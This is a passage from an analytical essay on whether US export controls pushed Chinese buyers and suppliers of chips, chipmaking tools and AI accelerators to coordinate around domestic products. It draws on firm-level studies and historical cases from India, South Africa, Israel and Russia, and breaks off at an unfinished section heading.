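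A company that designs its own chips can fit them to its own models and keep the profit a supplier would have made. It also avoids depending on Huawei, whose cloud business competes with those of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. During a shortage, Huawei would have to choose between supplying its competitors and supplying its own data centres. ByteDance and others with large businesses abroad also have reason to be cautious about Huawei's Ascend chips, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using them anywhere in the world might violate American export controls.

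In-house chips replace Nvidia's, but they do little to solve the coordination problem. When Alibaba's engineers improve the software for a T-Head chip, users of Huawei's chips gain nothing. Outside China, Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, even though they can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell them.

Several groups are trying to make it easier to run AI models on different suppliers' chips. In July 2025 the AI developer StepFun announced an alliance with chip designers including Huawei, Biren, Enflame and Moore Threads to make models and chips work together. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence leads work on FlagOS, free software that lets developers run the same model on chips from different suppliers. DeepSeek has published kernels in TileLang, a programming language not tied to CUDA. If these efforts succeed, a developer could switch suppliers without rewriting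 much code, and work done for one chip would help users of the others.

The industry might instead settle on Huawei. Huawei already sells about 60 per cent of the accelerators that IDC attributes to the five largest Chinese makers, and it wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Settling on Huawei would give China a single large community of users like CUDA's, but it would also leave competitors dependent on Huawei, which their own chips are meant to prevent. For now, the shortage protects the smaller suppliers because Huawei alone cannot meet demand.

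### Yields and memory

Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, but ABC News reports that demand still exceeded supply. Large chips are hard to make in quantity because a single defect can ruin one. A wafer holds about 80 dies, or individual pieces of silicon, of the size Huawei uses in its accelerators. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield, the share of dies that work, had risen from 20 to nearly 40 per cent in a year. At 40 per cent, a wafer gives about 32 working dies. That is enough for about 16 Ascend 910C accelerators, which need two dies each, and twice as many as at 20 per cent.

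If all 572,000 accelerators Huawei sold in the first half of 2026 were 910Cs, made at a yield of 40 per cent, they would have taken about 6,000 wafers a month. SMIC has enough lithography machines to process more than ten times as many advanced wafers, though it also uses that capacity for phone chips and other designers' accelerators. Unless yields are much worse than reported, a shortage of wafers alone probably does not explain why Huawei cannot make more accelerators.

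CSIS reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made more than two million of the dies for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies to get around the American ban. Part of the rise in China's domestic share therefore depended on manufacturing in Taiwan.

High-bandwidth memory is probably the tighter limit. The best comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled it before then. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT, the Chinese memory maker closest to producing it in volume, could make about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 accelerators.

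Huawei sold more than twice that number in six months, so it was probably still using foreign memory from its stockpile. Its newer chips may need less of CXMT's memory, since Huawei said in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design in the Ascend 950 series. The version in the 950PR is cheaper but only a third as fast as the H200's.

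## How much of China's change did the controls cause?

Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and AI developers buy more from one another than they did before the controls. They might have done so anyway, because over the same years their government spent heavily and their engineers gained experience. To isolate the effect of American controls, economists have compared Chinese firms affected by a control with similar firms that were not. Their studies generally suggest that controls hurt the firms they target and help those firms' domestic suppliers. These comparisons are much less useful for explaining how a whole industry changed.

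### The "China rule" of 2007

The best comparison is a control that BIS introduced in June 2007. It required licences for some goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use in China. The 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods, which BIS cut to 59 after exporters commented and officials reviewed the list.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the dropped categories as a comparison. Its sample contains about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers, some of which had imported goods from at least one of the 59 controlled categories before 2007. The others had imported goods from the 18 dropped categories but none of the 59. The study measures how much more the first group changed after 2007 than the second. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, the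 difference is the effect of the rule. The study applies the same method to the Chinese firms that supplied each group.

| Change after 2007, relative to the comparison group | Importers of controlled goods | Their domestic suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | No clear change |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | No clear change |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% | +361% |
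| Patent applications in other fields | +41.6% | No clear change |

The importers' purchases of controlled goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from all countries, so other countries replaced only part of the lost American supply. The controls probably caused smaller falls than these. Firms count as importers if they bought controlled goods at some point before 2007, while the comparison firms had by definition bought none. Factories don't buy the same machine every year, so the importers' purchases would probably have dropped even without the controls, while the comparison firms' purchases could only rise. This problem affects the results for R&D and patents less.

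The importers became more inventive in many fields, including some unrelated to the goods they had lost access to, and private firms drove the increase. But the importers' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms. By 2013, when the data end, their extra research had not made up for the losses the rule caused.

The suppliers' 361 per cent increase is from a very small base. Before 2007 the average supplier filed about one patent application related to controlled goods every fifty years, and afterwards about one every eleven. That is roughly 95 extra applications a year across the study's 1,321 suppliers of controlled goods. The suppliers did not clearly increase their R&D or their total patents, so they seem to have redirected existing work towards products their customers could no longer import. We would expect this if the coordination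 claim were right, but the study has no data on whether customers tested the products or promised to buy them.

The evidence on suppliers is also the weakest part of the study. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues took that year's suppliers and traced their patents back to 2000. This would miss firms that tried to make a controlled product after 2007 and gave up by 2013, but include those that succeeded. The comparison suppliers were chosen the same way, so comparing the two groups removes some of the bias. But if the controlled products were harder to make, more of the firms that tried to make them would have failed and be missing from the data, and the study would overstate how much the rule stimulated suppliers.

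The importers' increase in R&D is uncertain too. It is no longer statistically significant when the study compares firms matched on size, growth and earlier research, although the increase in patents remains so. The 49.1 per cent figure also depends on how the study treats the roughly two-thirds of pre-2007 observations in which a firm reported no R&D. The simpler finding that firms became 3.6 percentage points more likely to do any R&D is easier to trust.

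Patents are an imperfect measure of technical progress, because a patent can describe a machine that no factory wants. The study also counts utility models, which protect minor improvements and face little examination in China, along with invention patents. Granted invention patents rose too, so the increase was not limited to utility models.

BIS also did not choose the 18 dropped categories at random, since it considered their military value, how much of them American firms exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Beijing had also just launched its 2006 plan for technological independence. Electrical machinery was the largest group among the controlled goods, while optical and surgical instruments were more common among the dropped ones. If the plan favoured electrical machinery, importers of controlled goods would have done more research even without the American rule. The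 study checks whether ownership, tariffs and trade patterns could explain its results, but it does not control for subsidies by industry.

### What happened to firms on the Entity List

More recent evidence comes from the Entity List, to which BIS has added Chinese organisations in large batches since 2018. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 listed firms with similar unlisted ones. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and employment was 33 per cent lower. The loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before the big expansion of the list in 2020. Although the listed firms shrank, their solvency did not clearly change.

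These firms had an average of 637 employees before listing, so the results may not apply to giants like Huawei. The study started from 1,227 listed Chinese entities but could use only those with at least three years of accounts after listing. This excludes firms that closed soon after listing, which makes the damage look smaller than it was. But the study also cannot detect when a firm moved its business to a new affiliate outside the list, so such a firm would appear to collapse even though its engineers carried on under another name.

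*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that listed firms also invented less. Firms that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 went on to file 9.9 per cent fewer patents than comparable firms. When the study gives more weight to patents that later inventors cite often, the fall is 14.0 per cent, which suggests that quality fell as well as quantity.

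The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed no fewer patents after listing and may have filed more. The firms with American partners evidently lost collaborators as well as parts. In Ma, Wang and Zhu's model, controls cut off knowledge that used to arrive with imports. The model leaves out joint research, so it probably understates this kind of loss. Listed firms later worked more with inventors from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies, so some of the lost partnerships may have been replaceable. The list also did less damage to invention at firms with large patent portfolios, which included some of the strongest firms on it.

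Other studies have found that listed firms do more research, but several of them measure R&D as a share of a firm's assets, which can rise simply because assets fall. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined spending and assets separately for companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. They found no clear change in R&D spending, and only one of their three methods showed a clear fall in assets, of about 6 per cent.

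*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* does report more innovation at listed firms. Liu, Ruan and Zheng estimated in an earlier draft (2025) that these firms' annual R&D spending rose by roughly 200 to 250 million yuan. But listed firms spent an average of 684 million yuan, compared with 199 million at other firms. If spending in both groups had grown by 30 per cent, the listed firms would have added about 205 million yuan and the others about 60 million. Much of the apparent effect could therefore come from comparing large firms with small ones.

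The World Bank study's method is more convincing, because it matches each listed firm with others that had a similar history of patenting. But it covers only firms listed by 2019, and only their first few years on the list. Firms facing American controls also have reason to keep a new process secret instead of describing it in a patent. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that listing made most firms smaller, but weaker evidence that it made them less inventive.

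### How suppliers can grow while their customers shrink

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines business relationships that firms disclose in filings, press releases and other public sources. Chinese firms on American control lists lost American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers hardly changed. This is the most direct statistical evidence that controls bring Chinese buyers and suppliers together.

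It is still only a count of relationships, so a supplier of screws has the same weight as a supplier of etching machines. Disclosure may also change after a listing, because a Chinese firm has good reason to announce a new domestic supplier and keep quiet about a remaining American one.

Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that in the days around a listing, shares in the listed firm's Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 per cent more than market movements would predict, while shares in its American suppliers fell 2.93 per cent. Crosignani and colleagues find a similar loss of 2.5 per cent for American suppliers, or $130 billion across 156 firms. Over the following three years, the American suppliers did not find enough new customers to replace the Chinese ones.

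Share prices reflect guesses about future sales, and it is less clear that the Chinese suppliers became more inventive. In the January 2025 draft, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the suppliers' patents fell, though patents rose at other firms in the same industries. The later version reports that the suppliers' innovation improved, mostly at state-owned firms. The result is unreliable because it changed direction between versions.

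A listed firm can lose more than half its revenue while its Chinese suppliers prosper. Suppose the firm spends 100 a year on parts, 80 on American ones and 20 on Chinese ones. After listing, its revenue falls by 58 per cent and it cuts its purchases in proportion, to 42. If it now buys all its parts in China, its Chinese suppliers' sales to it rise from 20 to 42. Even if they won only half of the remaining purchases, their sales would rise slightly, to 21.

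The result depends on how much the firm already buys in China. If it had already bought 50 of its 100 parts there, its Chinese suppliers' sales would fall to 42 at best. Listing a firm therefore helps Chinese suppliers most when the firm depends heavily on American ones. As Chinese firms buy more of their parts at home, each new listing should help their domestic suppliers less and may start to hurt them. In the original example, Chinese parts makers sell 22 more a year, but their customer has lost more than half its business. China as a whole gains only if the parts makers use the extra sales to develop something that many other customers want.

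Cao and colleagues find a similar pattern in patents. They used citations to identify which technology fields build on which. When the US added important firms in a field to the Entity List, patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply it with ideas and fell in the fields that draw on it. A listing may therefore encourage work on chipmaking tools while holding back the products that need better chips.

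Some of the demand that American suppliers lose goes to suppliers in other countries. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed firms earned more after the listing, especially those in countries allied with the United States. They point out that Chinese firms bought more lithography machines from ASML before the Dutch government restricted those sales. But foreign suppliers don't always gain. Hayakawa and Ito found that Huawei's major Japanese suppliers reduced their exports to China in 2020 compared with other Japanese firms in the same industry.

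American firms also pull back from Chinese customers that are not on any list. After one of their customers was listed, American suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with other Chinese firms than they otherwise would have, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods on, or that it would be listed next. An unlisted Chinese chipmaker might look for a domestic supplier because its American one had become reluctant to sell.

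These side effects make it hard to measure coordination by comparing firms. If an American control leads both listed and unlisted firms to buy Chinese machines, the comparison will show no difference between them, even though the control has changed what they all buy. The coordination claim is that buyers move together, so the studies could miss much of the effect it predicts. They could also miss harm to unlisted firms that lose American suppliers.

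### Would China have localised anyway?

Gregory Allen objects that the October 2022 rules added very little to China's motivation, because Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency well before then. It already had the 2006 plan, the Big Fund and Made in China 2025, and it was pressing chipmakers to buy domestic tools.

Allen is largely right about the state, but some of what happened before October 2022 followed earlier American denials. The Big Fund's second phase, which made most of the state's investments in toolmakers, began in 2019, after the ZTE ban, and YMTC began replacing its American suppliers that year. Only the older plans came before the American measures that began in 2018, and those plans missed their goals. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that the October 2022 rules started China's drive than against the claim that American denial since 2018 sped it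 up.

Solar panels and electric cars offer another version of the objection. China makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels and most of its electric cars, and it came to lead both industries though no other country made a comparable effort to cut it off from foreign technology. Chinese solar firms bought their early production lines from Europe and the United States. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai and taught local suppliers to meet its standards. Chinese firms overtook foreign ones in these industries while foreign technology was on sale, so perhaps they would eventually have done the same in chipmaking tools without the controls.

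But solar firms did not need Chinese buyers to act together. In the 2000s most of their customers were in Europe, where governments subsidised solar power. A buyer also risked less on an unfamiliar panel than a chipmaker does on an unfamiliar tool. A low enough price makes up for a panel that produces 5 per cent less electricity, but a machine that etches slightly wrong can ruin the whole wafer.

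Electric cars required more coordination between carmakers and battery makers, and there Beijing closed part of the market itself. For several years in the late 2010s, it subsidized only cars with batteries from approved makers, a list that excluded the leading South Korean firms. Chinese carmakers therefore bought from Chinese battery makers such as CATL, which gained the orders they needed to improve. This supports the point that a government can bring about the same coordination as denial with less harm to its industry, because China could still import the machines and materials its battery makers needed.

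People also choose both industries as examples because China succeeded in them. It had less success with petrol cars. Foreign brands led that market for decades, although Beijing made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese firms. The C919, China's first large modern airliner, entered service in 2023 with Western engines. Before the controls, China's progress in chipmaking tools looked more like its progress in petrol cars and airliners than in solar panels. Several analysts put the domestic share of spending on these tools at about 10 per cent in 2021, fifteen years after the state adopted its plan.

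The best reply to Allen is that Chinese officials already wanted domestic tools in 2014, but most factory managers did not. By 2023 many managers wanted them too, because they had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei and could no longer get their own American machines serviced. If state ambition and money had been enough, purchases of domestic tools should have risen earlier.

But the delay could also have arisen because toolmakers need many years to develop a machine. The money Beijing spent from 2006 onwards may only have begun to produce tools worth buying around 2020, in which case the domestic share would have risen at about the same time without any controls. This objection seems stronger than the one about intent because it also explains the timing.

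Some of the later state subsidies that critics give as an alternative explanation were themselves a response to the controls. Hayakawa and Yang found that listed firms received about 23 per cent more in government subsidies than similar unlisted firms in the year they were listed, and the increase was clearest among firms facing the strictest licensing policy. The 50 per cent purchase rule may also have been a response, though nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether officials would have imposed it without the American controls.

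### A test of timing and place

State ambition, better machines and denial would each produce a different pattern in when domestic purchases rose, and for which factories and machines. Examining that pattern is one way to separate the three explanations.

| Main cause | When the domestic share should rise | Where it should rise most | Sales outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money and targets | When Beijing adds money or tightens its quotas | In plants that need state approval or funding | Little change |
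| Better Chinese machines | As each type of machine matures | Wherever the machine is good enough | Should rise too |
| Denial, or fear of it | Soon after each new control | Where American supply is least secure | Little change |

The October 2022 rules allow a fairly precise comparison. They restricted American equipment for factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below and flash memory with 128 or more layers, but allowed most sales for less advanced production. Researchers could take one type of machine, such as an etching tool from AMEC, and compare its share of new orders for production lines just inside and just outside those limits. An improvement in the machine should raise its share on both kinds of line. If its share rose much faster on the restricted lines after October 2022, denial would be the most likely reason.

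The comparison would probably understate the effect of denial. Factories outside the limits also feared losing their American suppliers, and Beijing enforced its purchase quota more strictly on them. Some may have bought American tools meant for older chips and used them to make advanced ones. Researchers could reduce these problems by looking at the first months after October 2022, but factories take so long to qualify a new machine that few orders would have changed by then. Orders for small trial batches would be more informative than orders for whole production lines.

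Some of the data already exists. State-affiliated chipmakers publish tenders that name the winning supplier and the type of machine, and China's customs agency publishes monthly imports by product and country. Research firms such as MIR estimate the domestic share for each type of machine. But the tenders leave out many private purchases, probably including most of those in Huawei's network, and seldom specify which chips a machine will make. The firm-level customs records that Liu and colleagues used end in 2016, before the ZTE ban.

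The best source would be the Chinese tax authority's records of sales between firms, which include product codes. They begin in 2014, too late to show who supplied whom before the 2007 rule but four years before the ZTE ban. With up-to-date records, a researcher could identify each chipmaker's suppliers before the recent controls and follow all of them afterwards, including those that failed. That would avoid the main weakness in the evidence on suppliers from 2007. Beijing has little reason to release the records, since they would also show Washington which Chinese suppliers matter most.

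MIR's figures allow a very rough version of the test. Before the controls, American firms led the Chinese market for etching tools and Japanese firms led in cleaning tools. Between 2021 and 2025, the domestic share of spending rose by 27 percentage points in etching and 7 in cleaning. If etching would otherwise have gained as little as cleaning, American denial accounts for about 20 of the 27 points. That estimate is probably too high, because domestic firms already had a larger share of the cleaning market than of the etching market in 2021, and Chinese etching tools may have been improving faster. Japan also introduced its own controls in 2023, so cleaning tools faced some denial too.

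Inspection tools fit the explanation less well. The American company KLA leads that market, and its Chinese customers have faced much the same controls as Lam's. Yet Chinese toolmakers still supply a much smaller share of China's inspection tools than of its etching tools. Chinese factories have as much reason to replace KLA's machines as Lam's, but they have fewer good Chinese machines to choose from.

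## When does denial align the target?

Denial can have very different effects on two products in the same country and industry, as it did on China's etching and inspection tools. Before imposing a control, a government would want to know which products will respond as etching tools did.

### Seven conditions

The ten-buyer example and the histories of Soviet, Iranian, Japanese and Chinese industry suggest seven conditions under which denial might bring buyers and suppliers together.

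| Condition | Why it might matter | A sign an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Near product: domestic suppliers almost have a usable product | Buyers can switch before shortages stop their work | A customer has tried it and ordered more |
| Market: home demand is large enough to fund learning | Later sales repay the losses on early ones | Units bought at home each year, compared with a foreign supplier's output |
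| Coverage: denial reaches the main buyers and leaves no good foreign alternative | No buyer gains by waiting for an exemption or another seller | Licences granted, sellers in other countries, smugglers' prices |
| Duration: firms expect the denial to last | Suppliers will build factories for customers they expect to keep | Long contracts instead of stockpiling |
| Inputs: suppliers can still get parts, materials and tools | A captive market is useless to a supplier that cannot produce | Where the hardest-to-replace parts come from |
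| Organiser: the state or a lead firm can assign roles and absorb losses | Somebody has to pay for failed trials and limit duplication | Who bears the cost when a trial fails |
| Tolerance: buyers can work with an inferior product | Suppliers get users while they are still learning | Less demanding uses in which faults cost little |

Coverage and inputs pull in opposite directions, because a state that denies a product thoroughly will probably try to deny the parts as well.

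### Chinese supercomputers after the Intel refusal

China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer is a popular example of denial backfiring. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department blacklisted four Chinese supercomputing organisations, citing nuclear weapons research. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that Washington had refused it a licence to sell them chips. In June 2016 TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese processors, ranked first in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second.

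But the refusal had little to do with TaihuLight. In *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, Feldman (2016) wrote that the refusal "probably didn't impact" the schedule, because the designers already planned to use the new Chinese processor. They had built a smaller machine with an earlier version in 2011. According to China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2016), a research programme in the 2011–2015 five-year plan funded TaihuLight. The designers could hardly have developed a 260-core processor and installed 40,960 of them in sixteen months.

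The banned Intel chips were meant for Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Intel had won the contract with a discount of nearly 70 per cent, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built Tianhe-2, planned to double its speed to 110 petaflops in 2015 with more Intel chips. After the ban, NUDT sped up work on its own accelerator, which it had already been planning, according to WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*. The upgrade described in Feldman's (2017) *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* came two years late, was about 14 per cent less powerful than planned, and kept Intel's main processors.

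Denial thus turned NUDT's backup plan into a working chip, but it did not unite Chinese supercomputing. *International HPC Activities*, a 2016 survey by Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, lists three separate Chinese efforts. One, at Sugon, seemed likely to use processors from AMD, another American company. The separate designs also created extra work for users. Ten people adapted one atmospheric model to TaihuLight, and the program grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000.

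Ten years later, China again has the top-ranked supercomputer. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2,198 petaflops and El Capitan, in the United States, at 1,809. LineShine uses a custom Chinese processor, and Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023. Nobody has confirmed who makes the chip, but Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* considers SMIC's 7 nm-class process the obvious candidate.

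The ranking leaves out most of the computers that large cloud companies use for AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine would not make the top five if those companies submitted theirs. A national supercomputer also needs few chips. LineShine's core count implies 45,360 processors, about as many as the accelerators Huawei sold every two weeks in early 2026. A state can afford to make that many even if most of the chips on each wafer are faulty, but a company that has to supply thousands of customers cannot afford such a high fault rate.

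### Indian supercomputers and a Russian rocket engine

In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India an advanced Cray supercomputer because it might have military uses. It sold India a weaker Cray for weather forecasting, under strict supervision. The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a substitute. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the first goal was to build a machine capable of a billion calculations a second within three years, for 300 million rupees. C-DAC delivered its PARAM 8000 in 1991, using processors from Inmos, an English company. Geospatial World points out that the American embargo therefore did not cover them.

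By 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad, but about a dozen Indian institutions were assembling their own. Then Washington relaxed its controls and Cray returned. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, found that even India's atomic research centre planned to buy a Cray, because the supercomputers it had built would need modification for some jobs. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, suspected the Americans of wanting to stop an Indian industry from developing. A former C-DAC engineer who had moved to Cray's parent company said that PARAM had given inexact results on a weather program. Bhatkar replied that the program was meant for a Cray.

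The buyers behaved like the chipmakers in the ten-buyer example where the ban ends too soon. India never became independent of foreign chips. The C-DAC machine that TOP500 ranked 246th in June 2026 runs on Intel and Nvidia processors and reaches 7 petaflops. According to an answer to the Parliament of India, the country now makes its own servers, network links and cooling systems. The 37 supercomputers counted in that answer have a combined capacity of 39 petaflops, less than 2 per cent of LineShine's.

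India's other well-known case involves the cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and lets a rocket carry heavier satellites. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India two complete rocket stages and the technology to make more, for 2.35 billion rupees, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime and imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos. Russia then renegotiated the contract, as Thakur (2014) recounts, and supplied seven engines without the technology.

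India's space agency, ISRO, began developing its own engine in 1994. The engine's first flight failed in April 2010, and its first successful flight came in January 2014, according to the agency's reports to the Parliament of India (2014). The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* argues that India should have reached this point two decades earlier and blames much of the delay on the denial. The Russian engines kept India's rocket flying in the meantime, which gave ISRO time to learn but also made its own engine less urgent. ISRO designed the engine and was its only customer, so there was no coordination problem for the denial to solve.

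India's commercial success with cheap satellite launches for foreign customers owes at least as much to cooperation as to denial, although admirers of India's response often cite those launches. In 2010, the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that ISRO planned to make them with a different rocket, the PSLV. The PSLV has no cryogenic stage, and its main liquid-fuel engine is based on a French design that India acquired by agreement in the 1970s.

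### South African guns and Israeli fighters

The United Nations made its arms embargo on South Africa mandatory in November 1977. South African troops had recently fought in Angola, where Soviet-made artillery outranged their own. The state arms corporation, Armscor, got shells and a gun design from the company of Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who pleaded guilty in 1980 to breaking American export law. By 1983 the army had the G5 howitzer, which could fire special shells nearly 40 kilometres. Iraq bought about 100 of them for its war with Iran.

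Armscor had much less success with aircraft. With Israeli help, South African engineers rebuilt old French Mirage fighters as the Cheetah, which the government unveiled in 1986. It cancelled a project for an entirely new fighter in 1991. In 1999, five years after the embargo ended, South Africa ordered Swedish Gripens.

Israel lost its main supplier of combat aircraft in June 1967, when France imposed an embargo and kept 50 Mirages that Israel had ordered. Israel's state aircraft company built a near copy, which it began delivering in 1971. A Swiss engineer went to prison for passing drawings of the Mirage's engine to Israel. The company's next fighter, the Kfir, entered service in 1975 with an American engine. The engine gave Washington a veto over exports, which the Carter administration used in 1977 to block a sale to Ecuador.

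Despite the French embargo, Israel could still buy better aircraft elsewhere. American Phantoms began arriving in 1969, so the Israeli air force never had to rely only on domestic fighters. Israel later designed an advanced fighter, the Lavi, largely with American money. The cabinet cancelled it by one vote in 1987, as costs rose and the United States pressed Israel to end the project. The air force kept buying American F-16s. Israeli firms did better with missiles, drones and electronics, many of which customers could add to foreign aircraft.

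### Russian processors without a factory

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Western governments restricted technology sales to its military. Russian officials announced plans to replace Intel and AMD processors in government computers with domestic ones. Two Russian companies, Baikal Electronics and MCST, designed suitable processors but relied on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the advanced ones.

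Most buyers could still get Intel's chips and had little reason to switch. When the state-controlled bank Sberbank tested servers with MCST's Elbrus processors in 2021, it found them too slow and short of memory. Moscow State University's main supercomputer used Intel and Nvidia chips, according to Dongarra's 2016 survey.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Russia. Russian buyers now had a strong reason to choose domestic processors, but the designers had nowhere to make them. Mikron, the established Russian manufacturer, produced chips at 90 nm and above, while Baikal and MCST had designed theirs for TSMC's 28 and 16 nm processes. Smuggled foreign processors were often more practical. Russia bought less than 1 per cent of the world's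 chips, so domestic sales could not easily have paid for a modern factory even if Russia could have obtained the machines.

### Fourteen cases compared

The table gives each industry a rough score on the seven conditions. "Part" means a condition held for only some buyers, products or years.

| Industry | Near product | Market | Coverage | Duration | Inputs | Organiser | Tolerance | Alignment | Time to a usable product | Remaining gap |
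|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mainframes from 1967 | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part: producers, not users | 5–6 years | 7–8 years behind IBM by the late 1970s |
| Iranian missiles from 1985 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by state order | About 8 years, probably with imported engines | Imports fuel chemicals and electronics |
| Iranian fighters from 1979 | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | No modern fighter | Decades |
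| Japanese chipmaking tools, 1976–80 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | 4 years | Foreign tools still about half the market |
| Chinese etching tools from 2018 | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | In use before denial | 37% of home spending in 2025 |
| Chinese lithography tools from 2019 | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | No advanced machine proven in a factory | EUV only at the prototype stage |
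| Chinese AI accelerators from 2022 | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part: many rival suppliers | In use before denial | Nvidia preferred for training |
| Chinese supercomputers from 2015 | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: three separate efforts | 2–3 years | None in the 2026 ranking |
| Indian supercomputers from 1987 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | About 4 years | Still uses American chips |
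| Indian cryogenic engine from 1994 | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | 20 years | Original engine replaced |
| South African artillery from 1977 | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by state order | About 6 years | None in range |
| South African fighters from 1977 | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Yes | No | Part | No new fighter | Bought Swedish aircraft in 1999 |
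| Israeli fighters from 1967 | Part | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes, by state order | 4 years | Went back to American aircraft |
| Russian processors from 2014 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | No, after 2022 | Part | No | No | Designs ready by 2015 | No domestic factory able to make them |

Tolerance, meaning whether buyers could make do with an inferior product, best separates the successes from the failures. Buyers in five industries could not. India needed twenty years for its engine, Iran and South Africa never built a modern fighter, China has no proven advanced lithography machine, and Russia lost its source of processors. Every other industry produced something usable within about eight years or already had it.

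This result is partly circular, because the best evidence that buyers cannot tolerate a product is often that they rejected it. Whether an industry had the inputs it needed is easier to judge independently, and it separates the industries almost as well. Four of the five troubled industries lacked those inputs. The Soviet mainframe industry also lacked them, and its machines worked but stayed years behind.

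Iran and South Africa allow a cleaner comparison, because in each country the same state organised both the successful and the unsuccessful weapons programmes under a single embargo. Neither the organiser nor the expected length of the embargo can explain why they succeeded with missiles and guns but not with fighters. These conditions may still be necessary. Every industry in the table had some kind of organiser, so we cannot tell what would have happened without one.

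Coverage has the least support, though it is central to the coordination claim. Japanese chipmakers and toolmakers aligned without any denial, and Iran built its missiles while other countries were selling them. But no industry in the table faced complete denial, so the cases cannot show what complete denial would do. Russia came fairly close after 2022, but it lost its foreign factories at the same time as its foreign processors.

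A large home market seems to matter where independent companies choose what to buy. China and Japan had one and saw at least some alignment, while India and Russia lacked one and saw very little. This is what we would expect if the coordination claim is right, but the evidence comes from a handful of industries, one of which faced no denial.

A nearly finished product helped, but Iran and India made up for the lack of one by buying designs or components abroad. Alignment was sometimes unnecessary. China built the world's fastest supercomputers while its design groups worked separately, because the state paid all of them. The Soviet bloc agreed on one computer architecture but still fell behind.

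### Failures that nobody remembers

Fourteen industries are too few to properly test seven conditions, which have 2,187 possible combinations if each can take three values. The industries are also not independent of each other. They come from only eight countries, four of the industries are Chinese, and South Africa's fighters depended on Israeli experience with the Mirage.

Successful domestic projects are also easier to find than failed ones. A country that builds a missile publicizes it, while a failed project may leave only a closed factory. Many targets never begin a project because they expect it to fail, and denial that discourages a country from trying is hard to distinguish from denial of something it never wanted. Histories of domestic weapons and computers therefore probably make denial look less effective than it is.

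Hindsight affects the scores too. China's etching tools count as a near product because chipmakers now use them. In 2021, the manager who told Nikkei Asia that nobody would bother with domestic machines might have scored them "no". An analyst working before the 2018 ZTE ban would have had information about AMEC's trials, which is better evidence than that manager's opinion, but might still have scored the tools wrongly.

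### Other frameworks for judging denial

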